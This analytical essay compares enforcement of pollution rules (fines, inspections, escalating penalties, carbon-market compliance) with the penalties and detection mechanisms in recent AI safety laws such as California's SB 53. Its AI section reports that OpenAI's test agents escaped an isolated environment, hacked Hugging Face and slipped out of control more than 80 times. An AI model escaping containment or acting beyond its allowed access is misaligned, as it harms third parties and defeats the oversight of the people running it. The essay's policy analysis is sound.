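| Effect doesn't fade, and some remains afterwards | 140 | 180 |
| Effect doesn't fade, and none remains | 120 | 120 |

Rotation helps if either of Sherman's findings holds, and helps most if both do. The calculation leaves out the cost of moving the team and assumes that offenders don't move to another neighbourhood.

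A randomised experiment in Philadelphia allows a partial test. In the summer of 2009, the police sent 240 new officers to patrol 60 violent areas on foot, in pairs, five days a week. The patrols lasted 22 weeks in some areas and 12 in the others. An earlier evaluation had found that they cut violent crime by 23% compared with similar areas that had none. Sorg and colleagues found that this effect faded in the areas with 22 weeks of patrols but not in those with 12. Neither group of areas showed any deterrent effect after the patrols ended.

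These results support only half of Sherman's argument. Moving officers before the effect fades should prevent more crime than leaving them in one place, but the police shouldn't count on a further benefit after the officers leave. If the effect holds steady for 12 weeks and ends when they leave, moving them every four weeks has no advantage over moving them every 12.

The comparison between the longer and shorter patrols is weaker than the rest of the experiment. Start dates depended on when officers graduated from the police academy, so the longer patrols began in March and the shorter ones in July. Differences between the seasons or the officers could explain part of the result. The finding of no residual deterrence is more convincing. Some commanders kept officers on foot patrol after the experiment, though less often and sometimes in other places, and any patrols that remained in the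 original areas should have made a lasting effect easier to find.

Some crime also moved to nearby areas during the patrols. This displacement faded in the three months after the patrols ended, and Sorg and colleagues think some offenders may have returned to their old areas. If so, crime could have risen again there even if the patrols had made some local offenders more cautious.

Rotation has worked better against speeding. Karplus and Wu discuss a study of rotating speed checks on Belgian roads. The checks deterred speeding, with little sign that drivers sped more at other times or on other roads. Karplus and Wu point out that slowing down is a small burden for a driver, and that a speed check is almost certain to catch anyone who doesn't. A power plant that expects a month of inspections has much more to gain than a driver does by waiting until they end.

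### Equipment that plants can switch off

A short campaign gives firms little reason to pay for permanent improvements. Suppose a plant without a scrubber can buy one for 500 or cut its output for a month at a cost of 40. If it expects only one inspection, it will cut its output. Even if it expects an inspection every two years, cutting output each time would take 25 years to cost as much as the scrubber. The plant would buy one only if it expected much more frequent inspections or heavy penalties between them.

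Most of the Chinese plants already owned scrubbers, but pollution rebounded anyway. Coria and Zhang's model suggested that compliance should last longer once firms have bought cleaner technology, since they are unlikely to remove it, but a plant can stop using a scrubber without removing it. Karplus and Wu suggest that officials may even have treated a scrubber as a sign that a plant was clean, and so watched these plants less closely. Equipment is more likely to produce lasting compliance when it costs little to run or when regulators can tell whether it is on. Among the Chinese plants, the clearest permanent change was the closure of six after the inspectors' visits.

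Permanent rules seem to have reduced pollution more than the campaign did in the long run. Karplus, Zhang and Almond (2018), in *Quantifying coal power plant responses to tighter SO2 emissions standards in China*, found that sulphur dioxide concentrations in smokestacks, as reported by the plants' own sensors, fell by 13.9% after a stricter standard took effect in July 2014. Satellite measurements showed a decline about half as large. The sensors may have overstated the improvement, although satellites also pick up pollution from other sources. Sulphur dioxide around the power plants in the inspection study continued to fall gradually from 2015 to 2018. Karplus and Wu conclude that the inspections did not contribute to this longer decline, and note that other researchers attribute it to further tightening of the standards.

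The reverse of a temporary enforcement campaign happened in the United States when a government shutdown from 22 December 2018 to 25 January 2019 sent home nearly all of the EPA's pollution inspectors. Zhang, Li and Khanna (2025), in *Coal plants emitted more pollution during the last government shutdown*, compared air pollution around 204 coal plants during the shutdown with levels on the same dates in the previous five years. Satellite data showed 15 to 20% more fine particles, and levels returned to normal when the inspectors came back. The weather and the plants' electricity output were much as usual. Zhang and colleagues think that operators saved money by turning down the devices that remove particles from exhaust, although they did not observe anyone doing so.

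Sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides did not increase during the shutdown. Sensors in American smokestacks kept measuring these gases continuously, whereas checks on particles depend on site visits and samples collected by hand. Plant managers could therefore expect the EPA to discover any excess sulphur dioxide once the agency reopened. China's central government also had continuous readings of sulphur dioxide, but it left most enforcement between inspections to city bureaus, which had little power over some of the plants.

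## What long records of regulated plants show

Most enforcement consists of scattered inspections and an occasional fine over many years, not month-long campaigns. In some industries, plants report their own pollution every month, so researchers can trace how plants behaved before and after each fine. Many plants in these records complied for years while regulators fined almost nobody.

### How long one fine works

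In *Regulator reputation, enforcement, and environmental compliance*, Shimshack and Ward (2005) followed 217 large American pulp and paper mills up to 1996. The mills exceeded their limits for two common water pollutants 423 times. Regulators imposed only 24 fines for these violations, averaging $48,000, and 15 of the 23 authorities in the sample imposed none.

This study is the source of the estimate, mentioned earlier, that one more fine cuts violations across a state by about 67% in the following year. Nearly all of the effect was general deterrence. The reduction common to every mill in the state was about 64%, and the fined mill's own extra response was too small to distinguish from zero. Mills apparently noticed when others were fined and reacted almost as strongly as if they had been fined themselves.

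The second-year estimate, about 27%, is so imprecise that the true effect could be anywhere from zero to most of the first-year effect. Shimshack and Ward did not estimate the effect for the third year or later, so their results can't show when a fine's influence ends.

A single fine is a brief increase in enforcement, so this fading is a kind of reversion. One explanation comes from the learning model described earlier, in which the quiet quarters after a fine gradually outweigh it. Shimshack and Ward offer a second explanation, that a real plant gives more weight to recent events because it may suspect that local politics or the economy has since changed how the regulator behaves. An old fine then counts for less each year, whereas a firm in the learning model gives a fine from five years ago the same weight as one from last month.

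Fines that were 10% larger reduced violations by only about another 1%. Formal actions without a fine, such as notices of noncompliance, had no detectable effect. Inspections reduced violations for a year, but the effect in the second year was only a sixth as large and not statistically significant. Mills seem to have responded mainly to evidence that the regulator was willing to fine anyone at all.

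The timing of fines probably explains little of the result. Violations would have fallen anyway if regulators imposed fines after an unusually bad spell, but such spells faded within about three months, and fines came on average more than five months after the violation. The small numbers are a greater concern, because the average authority recorded only two or three violations a year among these mills. A cut of two-thirds therefore means roughly two fewer violations.

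### Plants already within their limits

Violation counts may understate the effect of a fine. A later study, *Enforcement and over-compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2007), used records from 251 mills between 1990 and 2004. In an average month, only about 1% were in violation. The average mill discharged less than 40% of what its permit allowed of one pollutant and about 30% of the other. Yet when a regulator fined one mill, others in the state that were already well below their limits cut their discharges further, and these mills accounted for most of the overall response.

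Even a mill that usually discharges well below its limit can risk a fine, because its discharges fluctuate. The microorganisms that clean its wastewater are sensitive to temperature, light and acidity, and many treatment basins are outdoors. About half the violations for one of the pollutants came from mills whose typical discharge was less than half the limit.

Suppose a mill's monthly discharge averages 40% of its limit, with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. If discharges are normally distributed, the mill will exceed its limit about once every ten years. Lowering the average to 30% reduces this to about once every 33 years. Managers who have just seen a neighbouring mill pay a fine might think the reduction worth its cost. The same treatment process also tends to remove both pollutants, so managers worried about the limit for one will often reduce the other as well.

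The same reasoning suggests that plants could become less careful before the compliance rate falls. A mill that stopped worrying about fines might let its average discharge rise from 30% back to 40% of the limit and still comply in almost every month.

### The plant that pays the fine

The paper mills showed little specific deterrence, meaning that a fine affected the fined mill little more than it affected the others. Other research suggests that paying a fine matters in itself. Earnhart and Friesen (2012), in *Can Punishment Generate Specific Deterrence without Updating?*, returned to their survey of chemical plants. More respondents chose better maintenance after an imaginary fine, even though the threat of another fine had not changed.

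Earnhart and Friesen call this effect experiential deterrence. They favor the explanation that people judge how likely an event is by how easily they can remember an example, and a recent fine is easy to remember. They cite research in which video rental customers who had paid a late fee returned films late less often afterwards, even though the fee had not changed. In the survey itself the effect was small, at under two percentage points in a statistical model that allowed for differences between plants.

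Workplace safety provides stronger evidence. Earnhart and Friesen describe a 1990 study by John Scholz and Wayne Gray of firms regulated by the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Penalties had a strong effect on the firms that received them, even after the study accounted for general deterrence. Scholz and Gray assumed that managers have limited attention, so a penalty works partly by surprising them. If penalties work by drawing managers' attention, the effect should fade as managers turn to other problems.

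The results for paper mills and workplace safety may differ because of how word of a fine spreads. A state has few large paper mills, so their managers may soon hear when one is fined. A safety regulator oversees a far larger and more varied group of employers, most of whom may never hear about another employer's penalty.

### Escalating penalties for air pollution

American air regulators treat plants with bad records more severely, much as in Harrington's model. A plant that commits a serious or repeated violation can become a "high priority violator". It faces more inspections, higher fines and fixed deadlines. It can leave this status only after resolving every outstanding violation, including minor ones.

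The table shows how differently regulators treated US manufacturing plants according to their status, as calculated in Blundell (2019), in *When Threats Become Credible*.

| | Inspections per quarter | Average penalty per inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant plants | 0.20 | $45 |
| Ordinary violators | 0.27 | $302 |
| High priority violators | 1.12 | $5,941 |

Some of this gap would exist even if regulators did not escalate penalties, because high priority violators have often done more damage. But *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2018) describes a Texas oil refinery that paid more for the same kind of offence after its status changed. In 2011 a wrongly closed valve led to a leak of benzene and other chemicals, and the refinery became a high priority violator. The next year, regulators doubled its fine for a minor release similar to several before the leak.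 After further releases, the refinery made two investments in pollution control and monitoring, and it returned to normal scrutiny in 2013.

Blundell and colleagues estimated the nationwide effect of escalation using records of inspections, fines and investments from 2007 to 2013, with more than 2.3 million quarterly observations. They inferred from the timing of plants' investments how burdensome fines, scrutiny and new equipment were to plants. They then simulated a system in which regulators ignored plants' records. If regulators collected the same total in fines, damage from pollution would be 164% higher. Keeping damage at its actual level would require about six times as much in fines.

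These figures come from a simulation that assumes plants plan ahead and choose whatever costs them least in the long run. A plant whose managers thought only about the current quarter would respond less to the threat of future scrutiny. Still, the estimates suggest that the average fine is a poor measure of the threat a plant faces, because the cost of continuing to violate can be large even when the first fine is trivial.

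Escalation should also produce longer-lasting compliance when plants respond by investing, as the refinery did, provided the new equipment is cheap to run.

### Florida's tougher treatment of the worst plants

A change in Florida allows a more direct test. In June 2012 the EPA reviewed the state's environmental agency and found that its penalties for high priority violations were inadequate. The state then raised penalties for plants with such violations and inspected them more often, but barely changed its treatment of other violators. Blundell compared Florida's plants with plants in Alabama, Georgia and South Carolina, and separately with similar plants chosen by matching.

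Compliance improved among all groups of Florida plants, including those that had never been in violation. The estimated gains ranged from 0.15% to 43.1% and were largest among plants with a record of violations. Emissions of harmful pollutants fell by about 31%. Ordinary violators had good reason to respond even though their current penalties had not changed, because becoming a high priority violator would now cost them more.

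Plants with the highest expected compliance costs improved most. If regulators ignored a plant's record, we would expect the opposite, because a somewhat larger fine is more likely to sway a plant that can comply cheaply. Harrington's model, in which regulators do consider that record, can explain the pattern because low-cost plants already comply and a harsher threat brings more high-cost plants into compliance.

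The improvement continued into 2017, about five years after the review. Florida kept up its extra monitoring of high priority violators until then, so this is not residual deterrence, but it suggests that compliance need not erode while the tougher enforcement stays in place.

The study's main weakness is that the rise in penalties was not clearly unusual. Penalties for high priority violators went up in Florida and down in the neighbouring states, but the difference was not statistically significant. Florida's inspections of these plants did rise significantly compared with the rest of the country. If compliance in the neighbouring states got worse as their penalties fell, some of Florida's apparent gain would be a decline it avoided rather than an improvement.

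Publicity may have added to the pressure on the worst plants during this period. The EPA kept an internal watch list of high priority violators that were slow to resolve their violations, and the names on some versions of the list became public from late 2011. Evans (2016) estimated in *The Clean Air Act Watch List* that a plant's probability of violating fell by 10 to 15 percentage points after it first appeared on the list. According to Blundell and colleagues, the disclosure seems to have drawn attention from local politicians and environmental groups. The EPA abolished the list in 2014 and narrowed the criteria for high priority status.

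### Is there a Harrington paradox?

The Harrington paradox is the claim that American plants around 1980 complied with pollution rules most of the time, even though inspectors seldom visited and most states seldom penalised the violations they found. Economists have often treated this as established fact and built theories to explain it.

Nyborg and Telle (2004), in *A dissolving paradox*, traced the evidence for the paradox back to its sources and found it weak. Harrington wrote only that plants were "thought to be in compliance" much of the time. Several later papers cited him or his main source, a 1986 study that contained evidence of widespread violations. Two other studies of lax enforcement reported violation rates often far above 50%. Canadian data offered in support of the paradox showed six of nine industrial sectors meeting all their monthly standards more than 70% of the time,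 so there could still have been many violations.

For high compliance to be a paradox, obeying the rule must also cost more than the expected penalty. Reliable data on compliance costs are scarce, so researchers usually can't check this. If a filter costs $2,000 a year to run and the expected penalty is $3,000, high compliance is not surprising, even if $3,000 is small compared with the firm's profits.

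Nyborg and Telle then examined Norway, where the paradox seemed to hold. Between 1992 and 2000, firms that had to report their own emissions received an inspection about once every 27 months. Those with the greatest potential for environmental harm received one every 15 months, and those with the least every 70 months. Norway's pollution authority seldom sought criminal penalties for violations, yet it rarely found severe and persistent ones.

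Separating minor violations from serious ones made the pattern look less strange. Minor violations were common and drew little punishment. Serious violations were rarer, and firms that committed them faced a credible threat of harsh punishment. The overall figures for violations and penalties had combined the two kinds, so they didn't show that most firms heeded the strong threat even though many ignored the weak one.

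The authority usually began with a letter that described the violation and set a deadline for correcting it. A firm that complied in time normally heard nothing more, but one that missed the deadline could face repeated fines, the loss of its permit or a criminal prosecution, with a maximum sentence of 15 years in prison. The number of fines is a poor measure of the threat, because most firms could avoid a fine by correcting the violation in time.

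Infrequent inspections could also detect more violations than one might expect. Norwegian inspectors mostly checked equipment, maintenance and internal procedures, and could spend several days interviewing staff and reading records. A firm that had never set up a required auditing system would find that hard to hide, whereas an inspector who comes every two years will almost certainly miss somebody pouring waste into a river for five minutes a month. Violations that leave lasting traces can therefore have a high chance of eventually being detected, even if the chance of inspection in a given year is low.

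This explanation fits Becker's calculation, but it may not apply outside Norway. In the published version of their study, *Firms' Compliance to Environmental Regulation*, Nyborg and Telle (2006) conclude that the paradox is a hypothesis rather than an established fact, though they do not claim that it never occurs. Their evidence concerns the level of compliance more than changes in it, so the common minor violations may have existed from the start rather than resulted from a decline in compliance.

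### Europe's carbon market

Stronger evidence for the paradox comes from the European Union's Emissions Trading System, which began in 2005 and covers more than 12,000 power stations, factories and other sites in 31 countries. Governments issue a limited number of allowances, which firms can buy and sell. Each site must periodically surrender enough allowances to cover its carbon dioxide emissions, and it owes a fine if it falls short.

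Each country had its own regulator, so *Policing carbon markets* (Calel, Dechezleprêtre and Venmans, 2023) could compare different approaches to enforcing the same rule. Non-compliance was about 1% to 3%, depending on the measure. The paper estimates that regulators should have collected at least €13 billion in fines, but public records show only €2.1 billion. Compliance was high even in countries that reported no action against any violator.

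Official data in the later published version of *Policing carbon markets* put average compliance since 2006 at 98.8% of installations. An average this high could hide only a small decline. If compliance had started at 100% and fallen steadily, with a constant number of installations, it would have ended at 97.6%.

Differences in the probability and size of fines explained only about 12% of the variation in compliance, which means that somewhat stricter countries did not do much better. The estimate does not measure how much compliance depends on having fines at all. If every country's regulator posed a threat just strong enough to make nearly all firms comply, differences between the countries' fines would explain almost none of the remaining variation, yet compliance might collapse if all the fines disappeared.

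Harrington's explanation does not work well in carbon markets. The law commonly fixes the fine for excess emissions, so regulators can't charge repeat offenders more. Targeting them also loses much of its purpose. Under an ordinary pollution limit, a plant with past violations may find it expensive to comply and so need closer watching. But carbon allowances cost the same for everyone, so each plant saves the same amount by failing to surrender one.

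Calel and colleagues tested several other explanations. Some countries published the names of violators. This was no more effective for companies listed on a stock exchange, or for those with headquarters in the country that named them, though such companies should have more of a reputation to protect. Suspending offenders and having the regulator appoint a plant's auditor were both weakly associated with compliance, but further tests generally found no evidence that such measures caused it.

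One possible reason for the high compliance is that it was often cheap. Most firms received their allowances free. Firms that surrendered allowances gave up the chance to sell them, but the price crashed in the early years when it emerged that governments had issued more than firms were likely to need. A firm with spare allowances would have gained little by withholding them. The regulators whom Calel and colleagues interviewed were also pragmatic, often helping firms comply instead of fighting them in court. The researchers doubt that this will be enough as the limits tighten and complying becomes more expensive.

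False reports could also make compliance look higher than it was. Calel and colleagues checked emissions figures against Benford's law, which says that in many sets of real numbers, about 30% begin with the digit 1 and fewer than 5% with the digit 9. Invented numbers often break this pattern. When fines increased in the market's second phase, from 2008, signs of misreporting increased among smaller plants, which faced looser monitoring requirements. The evidence is only suggestive, but raising fines without improving detection may lead some firms to change their reports instead of their emissions.

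### Reasons to comply besides the penalty

A fine can bring other losses, including lawsuits, bad publicity and disqualification from government contracts. Earnhart and Friesen told their respondents to assume that the imaginary fine would bring none of these, but most still chose maintenance that cost more than it was expected to save. Respondents may have been thinking of the benefits of a good record, such as favourable publicity, which the instructions did not rule out. Some may also have cared about complying for its own sake, like the manager in Earnhart and Friesen's earlier model who gets a warm glow from it.

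Customers and neighbours can also put pressure on plants. Research that Shimshack and Ward review found that larger firms in closer contact with the public were more likely to join a voluntary EPA programme. Other studies linked pollution from plants and wastewater facilities to the character of the surrounding community. In the study of paper mills up to 1996, however, local incomes and house prices generally did not help predict violations once Shimshack and Ward accounted for enforcement. Communities may still affect compliance indirectly by pressing regulators to be stricter.

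A firm may also comply to stay on good terms with its regulator, which might otherwise delay a permit for its next project. This could help explain compliance among paper mills and chemical plants, whose regulators issue their permits. It is less convincing for carbon trading, where Calel and colleagues note that new agencies with narrow powers often run the system and can't put pressure on firms in other ways.

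A simpler explanation is that plants may have more treatment capacity than they need. Treatment systems come in large units, and a plant may also buy extra capacity because it expects stricter limits later. Once the system is running, the plant can stay far below its limit at little extra cost. But that cost is probably not zero. Shimshack and Ward cite a statistical test that rejected the hypothesis that paper mills would gain nothing by polluting more.

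All these influences change slowly, so they explain why mills stayed far below their limits for years better than they explain why discharges fell soon after a fine. Shimshack and Ward attribute much of the short-term variation to enforcement. The two explanations are compatible, since equipment and reputation could have kept a mill's discharges at around 40% of the limit while a fine on a nearby mill led to further cuts for a year or so.

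Plants that comply because of their equipment or customers should also keep complying longer than those in the learning model, because their compliance doesn't depend on overestimating the risk of a fine. But they are more likely to stop if costs rise or the public loses interest.

### When enforcement declines

American enforcement has weakened before without an obvious fall in compliance. Shimshack and Ward report that the EPA's civil enforcement actions fell by more than a third over about a decade ending in the early 2000s. By 2000, workplace safety inspections were less than half as frequent as at their mid-1980s peak. Yet violations among the 251 paper mills were most common in 1990 and least common in 2004, when none of the mills was fined for the two pollutants.

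The mills kept complying even though fines were rare, but this doesn't show that enforcement was unnecessary. Fewer violations leave regulators with less to punish, so better compliance may partly explain the fall in fines. Mills were also adopting cleaner production methods and recycling more wastewater. Violations might have fallen further if enforcement had stayed as strong.

None of these American plant records extends beyond 2017, so they can't show whether more recent cuts in federal enforcement have reduced compliance. The EPA's annual reports might not show it either, because the inspector general found in 2021 that they left out non-compliance rates. The closest direct evidence is from the 2018–19 shutdown, when fine particles around coal plants increased but the gases that sensors measure continuously did not. If cutting inspections does increase pollution, the increase will probably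 appear first where inspectors have to visit to detect it.

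## How large the penalties in AI laws are and who can detect violations

A regulator can use a sensor in a smokestack to discover within hours that a power plant has turned off its scrubber. No comparable instrument shows whether an AI company has tested a model for dangerous abilities or followed its own safety plan. AI safety laws rely mostly on documents companies write themselves, and the maximum penalties in the American laws are tiny compared with the largest developers' revenue.

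### What the laws require and what they can cost

SB 53, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, defined as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, which had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must publish and follow a safety framework, a document on how it will assess and limit catastrophic risks from its models. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if it could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage.

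According to a summary by PolicyRisk, a large developer must review its framework every year and publish any material change, and the reason for it, within 30 days. All frontier developers must publish a report when they release a new model, and they must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

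Each developer writes its own framework, so two companies can both comply while taking very different precautions. A developer can also loosen its framework and stay within the law by publishing the change. The danger could therefore grow even if compliance doesn't fall, just as pollution can increase when a regulator raises a discharge limit.

California's SB 53 sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Morrison Foerster's *California enacts AI safety transparency regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists the grounds: failing to publish or send a required document, making a prohibited statement, failing to report an incident and failing to follow the developer's own framework. Only the state's attorney general can sue. The penalty applies only to large developers, so smaller frontier developers have duties under the law but don't face this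 fine.

Legislators had considered much larger amounts. They cut the maximum in SB 53 from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. In 2024, the governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. It would have capped penalties at 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a model that took $500 million of computing to train, the caps would have been $50 million and $150 million.

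New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed the final version in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). It imposes similar duties to California's law and uses the same revenue threshold. The final version cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*).

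Illinois adopted the same penalties in SB 315, which also takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its main addition is a requirement that, from 1 January 2028, large developers arrange an annual audit by an independent third party. California and New York have no such requirement, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026).

The European Union's AI Act covers companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe, wherever they are based. These companies must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of their training data. Those with the most powerful models must also evaluate the models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Under Article 101, the European Commission can fine a company that breaks these rules intentionally or negligently.

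| Law | Maximum penalty | Who can bring a case | Penalties possible from |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | State attorney general | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | State attorney general | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | State attorney general | 1 January 2027 |
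| EU AI Act, Article 101 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | 2 August 2026 |

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has no penalties. President Trump signed it with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It covers internal controls and outside auditors, but *'Robust Internal Control'* (NDTV Profit, 2026) reports that it is voluntary and legally unenforceable. A company that dismissed its auditor would break a promise but face no legal consequences under the accord. If it kept telling customers about its audits, however, it might still face legal trouble, since states can sue companies that mislead the public.

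### Thirteen minutes of revenue

The Business Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $40 billion a year (*ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*). At $40 billion a year, a company takes in $1 million about every 13 minutes. The maximum EU fine of 3% of annual revenue would be $1.2 billion, or about 11 days of revenue.

The EU maximum for a fast-growing company would be lower, because the fine depends on turnover in the previous financial year. If revenue had doubled from $20 billion to $40 billion, the maximum would be $600 million. The American maximum could be higher than $1 million, because it applies to each violation. If a developer published a required document 30 days late and a court treated each day as a separate violation, the limit would be $30 million. SB 53 is too new for courts to have settled how to count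 violations.

A week's revenue also overstates what a company saves by skipping a safety test, because delaying one model doesn't stop sales of the others. If a week's delay cost the company 5% of that week's revenue, it would lose about $38 million. By Becker's condition, a company that cares only about money would accept the delay if the expected penalty were at least that large. A single $1 million penalty would be far too small, even if it were certain. A $1.2 billion fine would be large enough if the company had about a 3% chance of having to pay it.

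But regulators rarely impose the maximum. The state laws tie the fine to the severity of the violation, and the Commission must consider how serious an infringement was and how long it lasted. If the company in the example expected to be fined a tenth of the EU maximum, the chance of punishment would have to be about 32% to deter it. Regulators can also collect less than the law prescribes. In Europe's carbon market, they appear to have collected less than a sixth of the fines due.

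State penalties are also weaker because federal law might override them. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has opposed three federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). A developer that expects a later attempt to succeed has less reason to fear a state fine.

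A maximum penalty of $1 million may still be large enough to make companies comply with duties that cost little. If an incident report takes $20,000 of staff time to prepare, a 2% chance of the maximum penalty gives an expected penalty equal to that cost. But if the report would also lead to lawsuits or frighten customers, the company would save far more than $20,000 by not reporting. The same fine could therefore be large enough to make companies publish routine documents but too small to make them disclose a serious failure.

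New York and Illinois can penalize repeat violators three times as much as first-time violators. This resembles targeted enforcement, but the gap is much smaller than under American air pollution rules, where penalties per inspection are roughly twenty times as high for high priority violators as for ordinary ones. Both states also charge $1,000 a day for certain missed filings, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026) and a summary of the Illinois law by the software supplier Carahsoft. A company that earns $40 billion a year makes that daily charge back in less than a second.

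### How a violation might come to light

California relies heavily on developers to report their own failures. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours in some cases, according to the law firm ZwillGen. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. A shorter deadline helps only if the developer notices the incident and the law requires a report.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California later sued OpenAI. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of the escape in the weeks before the attack. OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control of the agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. A developer with poor monitoring may discover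 few incidents to report.

OpenAI disclosed the attack publicly, but SB 53 did not require it to, according to a Politico report described in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). Legislators had narrowed some categories of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The law also focuses on released models, and OpenAI has since asked California to extend it to models still in training or evaluation. Its proposal would cover only conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, so other dangerous behaviour during testing could still go unreported.

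Illinois will add an audit requirement, a check that doesn't depend on developers reporting their own violations. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the requirement as a move from transparency to verification. The auditor must have no financial interest in the developer, according to Carahsoft, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency also receive copies.

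However, the auditor checks the developer against the developer's own framework, so a company with a vague framework will find it easier to pass. The developer also hires the auditor, who may want to be hired again next year. Norwegian pollution inspectors could detect missing procedures long afterward because the lapses left traces, and an auditor who reads a year of records might do the same. A dangerous result that nobody wrote down would be much harder to find.

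Employees are better placed to notice violations. SB 53 bars frontier developers from silencing staff who have reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking the law or endangering public safety. Employees who work on the risk of critical incidents must receive a notice of their rights every year, and someone who reports a concern internally is entitled to monthly updates on the investigation. But the Legislature removed contractors from the protections before it passed the bill. An outside specialist hired to test a model could therefore have less protection when reporting a violation than an employee who reports the same one.

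The European Commission can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also demand documents, and Article 101 allows it to fine a company that refuses access to a model or supplies misleading information. The state laws leave testing mainly to the developers.

American officials can still demand information once they have a reason to investigate. Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI in late September 2026 and invited the public to report similar incidents. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted to the office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also accuses the company of answering subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had engaged constructively with the office (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking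 Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Even if OpenAI withheld as much as the state claims, the inquiry produced a number that the public didn't have before. But it began after an attack that was already public, so it is weak evidence of how often officials would discover a violation that nobody had noticed.

Competitors may learn little from what developers report. Large developers in California send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from models they use internally, and the office keeps these summaries confidential. Its reports on critical incidents will contain only anonymised, aggregated information. Paper mills cut their pollution after regulators fined a nearby mill, but a developer that reads only an annual total can't tell which company failed or what happened to it. A lawsuit by the attorney general would be much more visible.

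### Who would do the enforcing

Staff and budget figures for enforcing these laws are scarce. New York has the clearest funding arrangement. A new office in its Department of Financial Services will register developers, issue regulations and publish annual reports, using fees it charges the developers, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York governor signs sweeping AI safety law*. The fees could partly protect the office from the kind of budget cuts that have weakened environmental agencies. But the office can't sue a developer for penalties itself, so it would have to persuade the attorney general to take up a case.

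California and Illinois also divide the work between an emergency management agency and the attorney general. In California, developers report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, and the attorney general brings any case. In Illinois, they report to both. An emergency agency may need to hire people who can judge whether a report about an AI model is complete. The complaint against OpenAI lists California Attorney General Rob Bonta and eight other lawyers from his office, which gives some idea of the staff one large case requires, although they may have other work.

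The European Commission's AI Office has more specialised staff. The Commission has put the total at more than 125, but many of them work on research, policy and other parts of the AI Act, so fewer could investigate a frontier developer.

Unlike environmental agencies, all these enforcers have few companies to watch, because the revenue and computing thresholds exclude nearly every business that uses or develops AI. A dozen capable investigators could give each large frontier developer sustained attention but could hardly make a difference among thousands of hazardous-waste generators. The investigators would still need access to the right records, and the companies can afford to contest requests in court.

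### Cases so far

No penalty under SB 53 was publicly known by early December 2026, although a watchdog group had earlier that year accused OpenAI of violating the law. New York and Illinois could not yet impose penalties. The European Commission had held its power to fine for only four months, and a fine that soon would have been unusual.

A state can sue an AI company under laws other than its AI safety law. California's complaint against OpenAI, which Bonta filed on 16 November, cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law on its title page, but not SB 53, the state's AI safety law. The Unfair Competition Law covers illegal as well as deceptive business practices, so a breach of another statute can sometimes support a claim under it. OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

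The state is seeking $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the total would be $200,000, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The total could be far higher if the court counted every misleading statement or affected customer. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices he objects to and install better monitoring and more secure testing environments. Those orders could cost the company much more than the fines.

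## How companies have complied with AI rules so far

The AI safety laws are too new to show how compliance changes over several years. New York City's Local Law 144, which regulates hiring software, took effect in July 2023 and so has a longer record. It deals with discrimination rather than catastrophic risk, but like the safety laws, it relies on documents that companies must arrange and publish themselves.

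### Hiring software in New York City

Local Law 144 applies to employers that use certain automated tools to choose among job applicants or staff seeking promotion. Each year, the employer must have an independent auditor compare how the tool treats people of different sexes and races, and must post a summary of the results on its website. It must also tell applicants about the tool. The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, so one violation lasting a year could cost up to $547,500. The law doesn't specify whether each tool, each job posting or each applicant counts as a separate violation.

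Local Law 144 requires an employer to publish the audit results, but it doesn't require the tool to pass. A tool that selected half of all male applicants and a tenth of female ones could satisfy the law, though the employer would probably be breaking other laws against discrimination. Complying could therefore cost an employer with bad results much more than the auditor's fee, because anyone who wanted to sue could use the published results as evidence.

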